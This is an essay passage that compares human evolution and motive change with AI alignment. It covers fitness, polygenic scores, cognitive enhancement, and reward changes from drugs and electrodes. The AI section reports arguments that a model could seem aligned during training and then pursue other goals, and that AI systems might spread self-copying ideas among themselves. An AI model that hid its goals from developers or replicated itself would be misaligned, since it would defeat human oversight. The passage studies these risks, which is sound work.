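Steven Byrnes doubts that human motives track fitness closely. He imagines a boy, Bob, who at lunch wants to sit with the popular children and at dinner dreams of being a film star. An observer would call both wishes status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them. On Byrnes's account, the Approval Reward could make both prospects attractive without any concept of status. Inherited circuits could plausibly produce that reward, since it begins with other people's reactions, which Bob can observe. Those circuits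 could not reward him for inclusive fitness in the same way, because nobody knows how many descendants he will have until after he is dead.

Tyre later called the essay badly written and agreed that evolution did not make people pursue inclusive fitness, but defended the narrower claim that selection could give humans an abstract goal. Some people had argued that it could only give them a liking for things close to the senses, such as sweetness. Male sexual attraction often works that way, since a man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile usually finds her just as beautiful. Status seems different, because people care about their reputations on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

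This narrower claim seems right to me, and Byrnes's account mostly explains how it could be true. Selection can produce a motive that still tracks its object in unfamiliar settings if the brain can learn from an early, observable sign of that object. The motive can also persist long after it has stopped serving fitness. If Kaplan is right about modern parents, the example of status counts against the hope that durable motives keep people close to fitness, since parents keep their families small partly so that their children will succeed.

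### Gene variants that go with more schooling

Schooling is now one of the main ways to gain status, and geneticists can check whether the traits that keep people in school are spreading. They use a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it predicted schooling in earlier studies.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a genetic score for educational attainment for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women who scored one standard deviation above average had 0.084 fewer children than the average woman, who had 2.84, a difference of about 3 percent. For men the difference was 0.054 children. Adjusting for years of schooling reduced the effect among women only modestly, so the score also reflects something other than schooling.

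Nearly all of the difference came from early births. The score did not predict how many children a woman had from age 22 on. Women with high scores had fewer children in their twenties and more after thirty. They may have wanted children as much as other women did, but been better at avoiding pregnancy when young.

Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. This is fast for evolution, though too slow to notice in a lifetime. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component could be declining two or three times as fast.

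Britain shows a similar pattern. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) compared 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people with how many children they had. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health tended to have fewer children. The effects were strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and they reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later.

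Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory in which earning power has two opposite effects. A woman who could earn more can afford more children, but she also loses more pay for each hour she spends on them. The lost pay matters most to people with little money and to single parents, who have nobody to share the work with. The theory fits most of their results. They found that risk-taking explained very little, while educational attainment accounted for about a quarter of the typical effect. Much of the rest is still unexplained.

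Elsewhere the direction is different. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a Swedish study of men born between 1951 and 1967, in which those who did better on the army's cognitive tests had more children. Whether more intelligent people want different things is a separate question. Over the ten thousand years that Akbari and colleagues studied, the genetic score that predicts schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly before two thousand years ago. Selection in societies without schools could not have been for schooling itself, and they warn that the variants involved overlap heavily with those that affect the risk of diabetes. If the scores are comparable, Iceland's recent decline is about sixteen times as fast as the ancient rise.

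I take from this that whether ambition or curiosity raises fitness depends on the century, the country and the person's sex. A woman choosing between medical school and an early marriage can't feel which choice selection currently favors.

### What people infer about AI

Soares uses human evolution as a warning about AI. Selection made human ancestors better at problems such as finding food and managing allies, and the same abilities turned out to work on calculus and rocketry. Ancestral behaviour had also served fitness fairly well, but when people became able to reason about fitness, they did not start pursuing it. Soares expects something similar from AI systems, which might behave as their developers want during training, then become much more capable and turn out never to have shared the developers' goals.

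He thinks the asymmetry exists because good reasoning has much in common across subjects, so a mind that gets better at it in one place tends to get better everywhere. A mind can also discover its mistakes in reasoning by observing the world, but no observation will correct it for wanting something its makers did not intend.

Soares also separates two claims that people often conflate. He considers it obvious that humans are not fitness maximizers, since they regularly give up descendants for other things. He believes, though he finds it more debatable, that an AI that cared about human welfare only as much as humans care about fitness would produce a terrible future. His reason is that small differences between goals can matter enormously when a very capable mind pursues them to extremes. The evidence on donation and family size strongly supports the first claim but supports the second much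 less, since most people still want children and, as Jacob Cannell argues, there are a great many humans.

Byrnes and Quintin Pope object to comparing evolution with AI training. Evolution adjusted genomes, and each brain then learned its skills and desires within one lifetime. AI training directly adjusts the connections inside a network, much as experience adjusts a brain. On this view, the engineers who write the training code correspond to evolution, and training corresponds to childhood.

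Pope argues that the sudden leap in human abilities is no reason to expect a similar leap in AI. Brains learn all the time, while selection changes the genome only once a generation, and for most of history nearly everything an individual learned died with her. When people became able to pass on large amounts of knowledge through culture, their abilities grew far faster than selection could respond. AI training has no such gap, because what a network learns early in training is still there later.

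Pope also disputes a popular example, the love of ice cream. People learn to love ice cream by eating it, so they did not acquire the taste on the savanna and carry it into a city. A better test of whether a trained mind keeps its goals in new surroundings would be to follow a person who grew up as a forager and then moved to town. Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for things they don't want.

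I think Byrnes and Pope are right that lifetime learning is the closer match for training a network. The evolutionary comparison still has some use, because developers also run a slow outer search when they try many training methods and keep the ones that produce networks that perform well. Unlike evolution, though, they can inspect the results and choose their next change deliberately. Lifetime learning is not especially reassuring either. Byrnes remains worried about AI, partly because nobody knows how to write a reward function that would reliably produce good motives, and human children raised with care sometimes become cruel adults.

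dynomight adds a worry that neither comparison fully covers. Developers can choose what to reward in training, but if AI systems later learn from one another, the ideas that spread best among them may be ideas about making more copies, whatever the developers chose.

Human evolution is good evidence that selecting hard for a result doesn't guarantee a mind that wants that result. It doesn't show how often the wrong goals appear, because all humans share one evolutionary history and no other species has become able to understand what selection favoured. People learned about inclusive fitness in the twentieth century, long after selection had shaped what they enjoy, and learning about it changed their desires very little. dynomight reports that understanding where the wish for status came from reduced it by "essentially zero". But a modern AI system can learn what its developers want while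 training is still shaping its goals. There is no human example of how that would turn out, because no child has ever grown up with a brain that rewarded her for understanding fitness and pursuing it.

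## Whether better thinking alone would change motives

People who learned about inclusive fitness mostly kept wanting the same things. But learning one theory is a small change compared with a large gain in memory, speed, foresight and reasoning, so someone with a much better mind might come to want different things. Suppose a woman gains all of these abilities while her reward function stays the same, so that sugar tastes as sweet to her as before and a friend's contempt hurts as much. Would she still want what she wanted before?

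### The argument for constancy

A simple argument says that she would:

1. A person's desires come from her reward function and her learning history.
2. Better thinking changes neither of these.
3. So better thinking leaves her desires as they are.

Byrnes and Turner would both accept something like the first premise, though they disagree about how much support an old value needs from present rewards. The claim that better thinking changes neither source is true on the day of the enhancement, because the enhanced person still has the same reward function and the same past, but it becomes false as soon as she starts using her new abilities.

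On Byrnes's theory, the brain scores thoughts, but only those the person is able to have. Suppose this woman could never follow a mathematical proof before the enhancement. Now she follows one, enjoys it, and looks for another. Eventually she wants to be a mathematician. Her reward function is the same, but she has learned from rewarding thoughts that her old mind could not have had. The argument requires only that people come to want what they have found rewarding, including ideas, so it doesn't depend on the details of Byrnes's theory.

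Her old desires can change too, because many of them rest on predictions. Perhaps she wanted to run her department because she expected the job to bring respect and freedom. Now she can imagine the job accurately, with its thirty hours of meetings a week, and she no longer wants it, though she cares about respect and freedom as much as before.

Even without enhancement, people's particular desires change as they grow up. Enhancement could speed this up. If a person thinks ten times as fast, she may have ten years' worth of new thoughts in one year, and her family would have only that year to get used to a decade of change.

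A weaker version of the argument holds. Whatever she comes to want, she will have learned to want it under a human reward function, so her motivational structure will be the same. That rules out some strange minds but few of the kinds of people who have actually existed, since monks, warriors and stamp collectors have all had the same kind of reward function.

### Better ways to get the same rewards

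Someone who thinks better can consider more options, and the best of many options is usually more appealing than the best of a few. If appeal follows a bell curve, the best of ten random options is on average about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one, and the best of a thousand is about 3.2 standard deviations more appealing. The extra appeal may not bring more of whatever used to come with the reward, as in the example of the forager who could find ten meals.

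dynomight thinks intelligence is a large part of the reason that human goals came apart from fitness. People can plan, which makes them good at "reward hacking", or getting a reward without the thing that it used to go with. One of dynomight's examples is that people dig up rare minerals, make them into computer chips and use the chips to generate pornography. The reward involved is very old, but the desire for that product is new, and no one could have had it before somebody was clever enough to make it.

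The dynomight reader who thinks people would reject a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood objects that humans resist such substitutes surprisingly well. Some birds neglect their own eggs to look after enormous fake ones, but only a fairly small fraction of people give up their lives to drugs or increasingly addictive video games, even though both have been around for some time. The reader guesses that humans found new substitutes too quickly for selection to block each one separately, so they evolved a general aversion to substitutes for the things that matter most.

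The evolutionary part of this is speculation, but the observation seems right, and a better thinker might spot a substitute sooner. However, few people feel this resistance toward artificial sweeteners or contraception. It also depends on recognizing the new thing as a substitute. Hardly anyone avoids becoming a respected chemist because it seems like a fake version of being a respected hunter. A greatly enhanced person might find many satisfactions of that kind, which would take over her life without ever seeming fake to her.

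### Overriding impulses for long-term aims

Better thinking could also shift the balance between a person's impulses and her plans. The psychologist Keith Stanovich builds a theory of human freedom on this possibility in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He borrows Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators, such as genes, and vehicles, the bodies that carry them. People's interests can conflict with the spread of their genes, and Stanovich thinks people are the only vehicles that can notice the conflict. He uses the term "robot's rebellion" for the understanding and mental reforms that would let people set their own goals.

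How far people can rebel against their genes depends on what Stanovich, following the biologist E. O. Wilson, calls the leash between genes and behaviour. Susan Blackmore's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* explains that a bacterium is on a short leash, because its genes may specify precisely what it does in given circumstances. Longer-lived and more complex animals meet too many situations for that. NASA's engineers had a similar problem with their Mars explorer. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer it like a car, so they gave it general goals and enough flexible intelligence to pursue them. Humans are on a very long leash of this kind, which leaves room for behaviour that serves the person but does nothing for her genes.

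Stanovich describes these mental processes in more detail in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, a recent Beautiful Minds interview. Some, including emotional reactions and well-practised habits, run automatically whenever something triggers them. Slower reasoning can do what he calls decoupling, in which a person models an imagined situation and keeps it separate from her picture of the real one. She can then try out an action in thought before taking it, or try out a goal by asking what her life would be like if she wanted something else. Decoupling takes a lot of effort, and Stanovich conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, mainly measure how well people can sustain it.

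If he is right, an enhancement that made decoupling easy would remove one of the main obstacles to overriding an impulse. A woman looking at a cake could then picture herself at seventy in detail, for as long as she liked, with no more effort than it takes to look at the cake.

Stanovich's own measurements give the best reason for doubt. He and his colleagues tested people on many components of rational thinking. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.45 to 0.55 with several of them, including reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, and at 0.25 to 0.35 with avoiding overconfidence and not letting the wording of a choice affect the decision. The correlation was fairly low for temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. A long-term plan requires people to work out what will happen and be willing to wait for it, and more able people are clearly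 better at working it out but only slightly more willing to wait.

It is also unclear which aims more overriding would serve. Stanovich sides with the person, or "vehicle". Blackmore asks why anyone's reasoning should lead them to do the same. Someone might just as rationally conclude that humans are a disaster for the planet and put the ecosystem first, or that great science and literature matter more than any individual. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* adds that a person's own goals may not be good for her, as when a drug addict wants to keep taking drugs.

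A person's impulses are sometimes better than their plans. Stanovich discusses Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty about it because of what the people around him have taught him. Readers want Huck to follow his gut feeling. Stanovich replies that Huck never examined the beliefs behind his guilt, and that better analysis would have led him to reject them. That may be true of Huck, but intelligent people can also use their reasoning to justify what their neighbours already believe.

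A better thinker would not need to fight most of her impulses. Stanovich now emphasizes that the vast majority of automatic responses are rational, and that they cause trouble in particular situations where they conflict with a person's considered aims. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, criticize the usual standard of rationality. They accept that methods from mathematics and economics are useful for modern goals such as producing scientific knowledge, but they see no justification for measuring human rationality by them, because from an evolutionary perspective those are the wrong goals. This is a fair objection to calling an ancestral way of reasoning defective. It matters less for predicting what an enhanced person would do, since she will presumably judge her impulses by her own goals, regardless of what her ancestors' brains were good for.

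Some impulses also carry information. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a liking for food makes up for poor judgment about famine. Someone whose judgment improved would need the liking less and might reasonably overrule it more often, but she would still have it.

### Learning where a value came from

A better thinker might also reject some of her values after working out why she has them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain this kind of argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species is native to Australia), but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

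According to an evolutionary debunking argument, people are not justified in holding their values, because those values were strongly shaped by natural selection. Selection favoured whatever led to descendants, which has no evident connection with what is truly good or right. In Sharon Street's version, nothing suggests that knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if human values matched them.

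Some versions of the evolutionary argument against moral values target all of them, and others only a few. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for universal benevolence. Isaac Wiegman attacks the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and François Jaquet attacks the habit of favouring one's own species. Joshua Greene argues that values based on duties have less justification than values based on consequences. Someone who accepted all four arguments would be far more impartial than most people. If enhanced people found them convincing, they might also become more impartial and give less special treatment to friends and relatives.

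The versions that target every value are harder to act on. If selection discredits all of a person's values, it also discredits whatever she would use to choose new ones, so she has no obvious alternative to keeping the values she has. Some philosophers reject the arguments because the same reasoning would discredit too many other beliefs. Others avoid the problem by holding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On this view, morality could be like table manners, which people keep even after learning that they could easily have been different, because manners depend only on what people accept.

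A more practical objection is that most motives are not beliefs, so they have no justification to lose. A woman who likes pastry isn't making a claim that evolutionary theory could refute. That may be why dynomight's wish for status survived an explanation of its origin. One blogger's introspection is weak evidence, but biologists who teach Hamilton's rule presumably still love their sisters.

Motives that depend on a factual belief are more vulnerable. Suppose a man wants children because he hopes to live on in them. Stanovich points out that a person's genetic contribution halves with each generation, so a descendant five generations later gets about one thirty-second of their genes from that person. He quotes Dawkins's remark that Elizabeth II, a direct descendant of William the Conqueror, quite probably carried none of William's genes. If the man understood this, he might well lose that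 hope. He might still want children if he also had a reason that didn't depend on the belief, such as liking the idea of teaching someone to fish.

Dale and Saad wrote about debunking arguments because they worry that an advanced AI might change its values after encountering one. They note that this could happen whether or not the argument is sound. The same is true of people. A more intelligent person should be harder to fool with a bad argument, but she will also encounter or invent many more arguments, and accepting a single bad one could be enough to make her abandon a value she had good reason to keep.

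### Ability and motives among people today

People already differ a good deal in cognitive ability, so researchers can look at whether their motives differ with it. The largest collection of evidence is *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023). It combines 1,325 studies from more than 50 countries, according to its chapter *Our Methodology*. The table gives the correlations of some personality traits with general mental ability, adjusted for measurement error. The last column comes from *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, which leaves out one very large American sample.

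| Trait | All samples | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Openness | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Ambition | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Narcissism | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Extraversion | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Openness is a general trait that covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for new ideas. Its correlation of 0.26 with ability means that someone with an IQ of about 130, two standard deviations above average, will on average be more open than roughly 70 percent of people, but more ambitious than only about 55 percent. Able people enjoy thinking more than others do, but they seem about as sociable, vain and agreeable as everybody else.

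The compassion figure shows why the last column matters. Project Talent supplied about 355,000 of the 358,000 people behind the original estimate, and without them the correlation disappears. This gives very little support to the hope that greater intelligence alone will make people kinder.

Averages can also hide variation between groups. Stanek and Ones estimate that the true correlation with ambition lies between −0.16 and 0.29 in four fifths of settings. The correlation with openness depends on the kind of thinking, from 0.09 for fluid ability in general to 0.20 for finding patterns and 0.31 for step-by-step reasoning. These correlations can't show that ability produces the interest in ideas, because curious children may get more practice at the skills that ability tests measure.

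The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gives more direct evidence of what people want out of life than personality traits do. According to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness* (2022), it has followed more than 5,000 people since 1971. Before they turned thirteen, several hundred of them scored at least 700 on the mathematical part of the SAT, a test for university applicants, or 630 on the verbal part. About one child in 10,000 does that well. When participants were around fifty, the researchers asked them what made their lives worth living, and counted how many mentioned family and how many mentioned work.

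| Ability in childhood | Family: men | Family: women | Work: men | Work: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 60% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 60% | 66% | 20% | 18% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 68% | 75% | 18% | 25% |

The most able group achieved much more. About 20 percent of them held positions such as a tenured post at a research university or a senior job in a very large company, compared with 13 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women in the top 1 in 100. Yet they mentioned family slightly more often than the less able groups did. They also mentioned work more often than the top 1 in 100 did, so their priorities may differ modestly, but they clearly still valued family.

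Differences between men and women persisted too. A quarter of the women in the most able group said they would work less than 40 hours a week even in their ideal job, compared with fewer than a tenth of the men. Across many questions about work and life, the sex differences in this group correlated at 0.75 or more with those in each of the less able groups.

About 69 percent of the most able group took part in the survey, and people whose lives had gone badly may have been less likely to answer. People also tend to say "family" when a researcher asks them about the meaning of life. The table has no comparison group of people with ordinary ability. Still, if great ability regularly made people lose their ordinary attachments, the table should show some sign of it.

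### Beyond the human range

These results support the view that motives would stay constant more strongly for small enhancements than for large ones. The top 1 in 100 people in intelligence begins about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the top 1 in 10,000 about 3.7, a difference of roughly 21 IQ points. If the trend continued in a straight line, a person ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would be 2.6 standard deviations more open than average, but nobody has tested such a person, and there is no reason to expect the trend to stay linear that far out.

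Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that there is no threshold above which extra ability stops contributing to achievement. Even within the top 1 percent, differences in ability help to predict outstanding accomplishments. People's stated attachments have remained fairly stable even though extra ability continues to have effects across the range they studied.

But other features of human life may explain that stability, and a greatly enhanced person might lose them. A gifted mathematician still needs a landlord, colleagues and usually a spouse, most of whom understand him well enough to notice if he behaves badly. He also can't invent new pleasures at will. And if a proxy fails only at a level of ability that nobody alive has reached, comparing living people won't reveal the failure.

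The people in these studies also grew up with their abilities. They had decades to fit their desires to their talents, with parents and teachers correcting them. An adult who gained the same ability in a month would have to make those adjustments afterwards. And natural differences in ability don't isolate the effect of better thinking, because the genes and upbringing that made a person clever may also have affected her reward function.

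### Tenfold foresight and a wish for admiration

A hypothetical medical researcher badly wants other people's admiration and can predict the results of her choices about one year ahead. She can publish a striking claim based on weak evidence or carry out a slow, careful study. With the claim, she would gain 10 units of admiration a year for two years, then lose 5 a year for the next eight as colleagues found the mistakes. With the study, she would gain 1 a year for two years, then 6 a year for the next eight. An enhancement then lets her predict results ten years ahead and changes nothing else.

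| | Striking claim | Careful study |
|---|---|---|
| She foresees one year | 10 | 1 |
| She foresees ten years and values them equally | −20 | 50 |
| She foresees ten years, but values each year half as much as the one before | 12.5 | 4.5 |

If she can foresee only one year ahead, she publishes the claim. If she can foresee ten, she chooses the careful study, provided she values later years as much as the next one. Over time she may come to like careful work for its own sake, a new learned desire that develops from the old one. But if she is very impatient, she still publishes the claim, even though she can foresee the result. Stanovich's results on temporal discounting suggest that more foresight would not automatically make her more patient.

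Her foresight might also change whose admiration she wants. If she can predict every word of her colleagues' praise, she will learn less from it, though she may still enjoy it. Other enhanced people would be harder to predict. If she began to look up to them, she would gradually come to want what they admired, as the boy with the skateboarding neighbour came to want baggy jeans.

If she does turn to careful studies, her old colleagues might conclude that the enhancement had made her less vain, but the careful study brings her more only because other people would eventually find the mistakes in the striking claim. If she became able to tell which mistakes nobody would ever find, a striking claim with only those mistakes would bring her 10 units a year for all ten years, or 100 in total, twice what the careful study offers.

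## What drugs and electrodes have done to human motives

Doctors have been altering patients' reward systems for decades, usually while trying to treat something else. The patients come to want different things but mostly stay about as intelligent as they were, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to the researcher who gained foresight and nothing else.

### New compulsions in Parkinson's disease

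Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that supply dopamine to the regions controlling movement. Drugs called dopamine agonists activate the same receptors as dopamine and make movement easier. They also act on the circuits involved in learning from reward, and some patients who never cared for gambling begin to lose their savings at it. Others start to shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Gatto and Aldinio (2019), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, describe the financial and legal consequences as devastating in some cases.

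The largest survey is the DOMINION study, which Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010. They assessed 3,090 treated patients, once each, at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. About 14 percent had at least one of these compulsions, and nearly a third of those patients had more than one. The rate was 17 percent among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 7 percent among the rest.

A single assessment misses compulsions that have already passed or haven't started yet. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a guideline of the German Society of Neurology, also cites a French study in which 46 percent of patients developed a compulsion within five years. The patients were fairly young and most took agonists, so the figure is probably too high for Parkinson's patients in general.

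*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, gives a similar figure of about 45 percent at one point in time. It covered more kinds of behaviour, including excessive devotion to a hobby. Binge eating was the most common, at 23 percent, and gambling the least common, at 4 percent.

These percentages are hard to compare, because a questionnaire about urges picks up many people who have no disorder. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson’s disease patients* reviews a study of 103 patients who had not yet taken any Parkinson's drug. Of these, 17.5 percent screened positive for a compulsion, about the same share as among healthy people, but none met the diagnostic criteria. Comparisons within one study are more informative, and both DOMINION and the European survey found more compulsions among people on agonists. Doctors tend to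 prescribe agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to gambling anyway. But people who take the same drugs for restless legs also sometimes develop compulsions, so Parkinson's can't be the whole explanation.

One plausible mechanism is that an agonist keeps stimulating dopamine receptors during the dips in dopamine that follow a disappointment, so the brain may learn less from losing than from winning. In 2004, Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients on medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, and that patients off medication did the reverse.

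An invented slot machine shows how much difference this could make. Each play has a one in ten chance of winning 8 euros and otherwise loses 1 euro, so the player loses 10 cents a play on average. A learner who adjusts her estimate equally after good and bad surprises ends up valuing a play at about −0.10. Now suppose that bad surprises count for only half as much. Her estimate *V* settles where the two kinds of surprise balance:

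0.1 × (8 − *V*) = 0.5 × 0.9 × (*V* + 1)

This gives a *V* of about 0.64. She has seen the same wins and losses, but she comes to value each play as if it earned her 64 cents. She could still work out the odds correctly on paper.

If this is right, the drug mainly changes the learning process, and patients learn new desires as a result. It may also strengthen wanting directly. The reward function could be largely unchanged, since money, food and sex attracted these patients before they were ill. Which compulsion develops presumably depends on the patient's history and surroundings, so someone with no access to a casino or a betting website is more likely to shop compulsively.

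The change appears to be at least partly reversible. In the French study, compulsions gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking the drugs than among those still on them, though the survey can't show that stopping caused the difference. Patients who stop may also lose some control over their movements along with the compulsion.

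Most of these patients do not seem to endorse their new desires. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes people who try to control the behaviour and fail, and others who crave the dopamine drug even when they have no movement symptoms. However, doctors define these disorders as failures to resist a harmful impulse, which excludes most people who might welcome their new desires. A retired accountant who took up poker while taking a dopamine agonist, enjoyed it and could afford it would not be counted in the 14 percent.

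### A new taste in music

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch man, Mr. B., who had lived with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward circuitry in the striatum. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his score on a 40-point symptom scale fell from 33 to 8.

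Mr. B. had never been a great music lover, but for decades he had liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, most of all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulators ran down or were accidentally turned off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

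Mantione and colleagues considered whether the music was a new obsession, but thought not, because he enjoyed it, felt no anxiety beforehand and did not mind when something stopped him from listening. Perhaps the stimulation first made him confident, and the music then suited his new image of himself. He walked up and down the room to it, feeling like the hero of a film.

On either account, a learned desire changed because his brain scored his experiences differently. But the old desire survived years of listening to Johnny Cash, and he went back to the Rolling Stones as soon as the current stopped. This fits Steven Byrnes's view that a value needs continuing support from the reward system better than it fits Alex Turner's emphasis on habits built by past rewards. However, this is only a taste in music, and a man's loyalty to his children might not depend on electrical stimulation in the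 same way.

Mr. B. endorsed the change enthusiastically. He felt calm and assertive, and called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version. But he was one patient, and he knew he had electrodes in his head. Nobody switched the stimulation on and off without telling him and recorded which songs he chose, which would have separated the effect of the current from the effect of knowing about it.

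*Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* mentions a second patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a woman who stopped smoking and lost a lot of weight after stimulation of the same region. It was unclear whether the stimulation caused these changes directly or whether she found it easier to change her habits once she was less ill.

Researchers disagree about how often stimulation changes personality more broadly. In 2006, Schüpbach and colleagues reported interviews with 29 Parkinson's patients who had electrodes in a different region, the subthalamic nucleus. About two thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argued that ethicists had inflated the problem by repeatedly citing the same few cases, with little systematic evidence that stimulation itself was responsible. Surgery often allows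 patients to take less dopamine medication, and this reduction can make them apathetic. A person who suddenly recovers from a long illness may also have to make changes in their marriage and career. But a standard personality questionnaire could easily miss a change as specific as Mr. B.'s. I don't think the evidence supports any particular rate.

Surgeons can also change the reward system permanently. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 systematic review, covers operations that destroyed part of the nucleus accumbens to treat addiction to heroin and other opioids. In one group of 78 patients, 54 percent were still abstinent after four years. In another study, some former heroin users had more appetite, a stronger sex drive and greater overall satisfaction after the operation. But in a series of 28 patients, the relapse rate rose over time, reaching 57.5 percent after more than six months.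 Evidently, damaging one part of the reward circuitry often leaves the desire for heroin in place or allows it to return.

### Pressing the button

Unlike Mr. B., a few patients could use their electrodes to give themselves a burst of pleasure whenever they liked. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

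Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case history of a woman with a brain implant. She kept the current at 75 percent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. At the worst times she did this all day, neglecting her family and her personal hygiene, and the finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She tampered with the device to get more current, even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

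Portenoy and colleagues found that her verbal abilities got worse during stimulation, while her visual and spatial processing improved. Her left side also became weak and numb. Her case is therefore not an example of someone with an intact mind calmly choosing the dial over her family.

The electrode bypassed the ordinary inputs to her reward function, and her brain then learned to want the dial. Switching off the current ended the sensations but not the learned desire, as her demands for the device show. She could still reflect well enough to see the danger and ask for help, but she had no way to make that judgment last longer than a short break.

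Portenoy and colleagues conclude that deep brain stimulation has the potential to cause addiction. One case is enough to establish that, but not to show how common the problem would be. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in well over 100,000 people, and published cases of compulsive self-stimulation are rare. Mind Hacks mentions one from 2005, a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got by switching his stimulator on and off. The rarity isn't very reassuring, because hardly anyone has had the opportunity that this woman had. Most electrodes are in places that don't produce such feelings, and doctors usually restrict how far patients can adjust them.

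Reward pathways have been stimulated electrically much more often in animals than in humans. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that jumped hurdles or crossed an electrified grid to reach a lever that stimulated these pathways. Given continuous access, some rats pressed the lever for 24 hours or more, until they collapsed from exhaustion. One macaque gripped its control so tightly that the experimenter had to wait for it to let go. A mechanic later solved the problem with a motor built to retract an aircraft's landing gear.

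Even so, animals differ in how much they will endure for stimulation. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, a 2026 mouse study, used light to stimulate dopamine neurons whenever a mouse poked its nose into a hole. When the researchers began pairing every third stimulation with a foot shock, some mice quickly cut back and others carried on. The two groups had already behaved differently while learning to trigger the light, so their history of self-stimulation may have affected how they responded to the shocks. People would presumably vary at least as much, and unlike a mouse in a test chamber, they have jobs and friends to compete with the button.

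It is also unclear how much pleasure such stimulation gives. The woman with the thalamic electrode became aroused, but the short bursts never brought her to orgasm. Kent Berridge has suggested that some famous "pleasure electrodes" in people mostly produced wanting, with less liking than their reputation implies.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath carried out the best-known of those experiments. In one from 1963, his group gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button connected to electrodes in his brain, then varied which electrode each one activated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* discusses this experiment as a clear example of mind control. In 1972 Heath stimulated the brain of a suicidally depressed gay man, known as B-19, to see whether this would lead him to have sex with a female prostitute. It did, but one encounter arranged by a psychiatrist is very poor evidence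 that electrodes can redirect a person's sexual desires.

The essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, which discusses enhancing human researchers, uses the thalamic case to argue that wireheading, or directly stimulating one's own reward system, is a "behavioral attractor", a pattern that people fall into and can't easily leave. (The essay describes the patient as epileptic, but she had the implant for pain.) Its author expects most such traps to be debilitating, which would make the people caught in them less dangerous to others, and hopes that better self-understanding would help people avoid them. The patient knew what the dial was doing to her life but still wanted it back within a short time, which suggests that self-understanding would help mainly before someone first uses the stimulation.

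### Semaglutide and the desire to drink

Drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, have altered the appetites of millions of people, whereas electrodes have altered the motives of fairly few. Doctors prescribe these drugs for diabetes and obesity, but many patients have also reported losing interest in alcohol. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* examined the health records of 83,825 people with obesity. Those who took semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, had a 50 to 56 percent lower risk of alcohol use disorder over a year than those who took other weight-loss drugs. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so randomized trials are better evidence.

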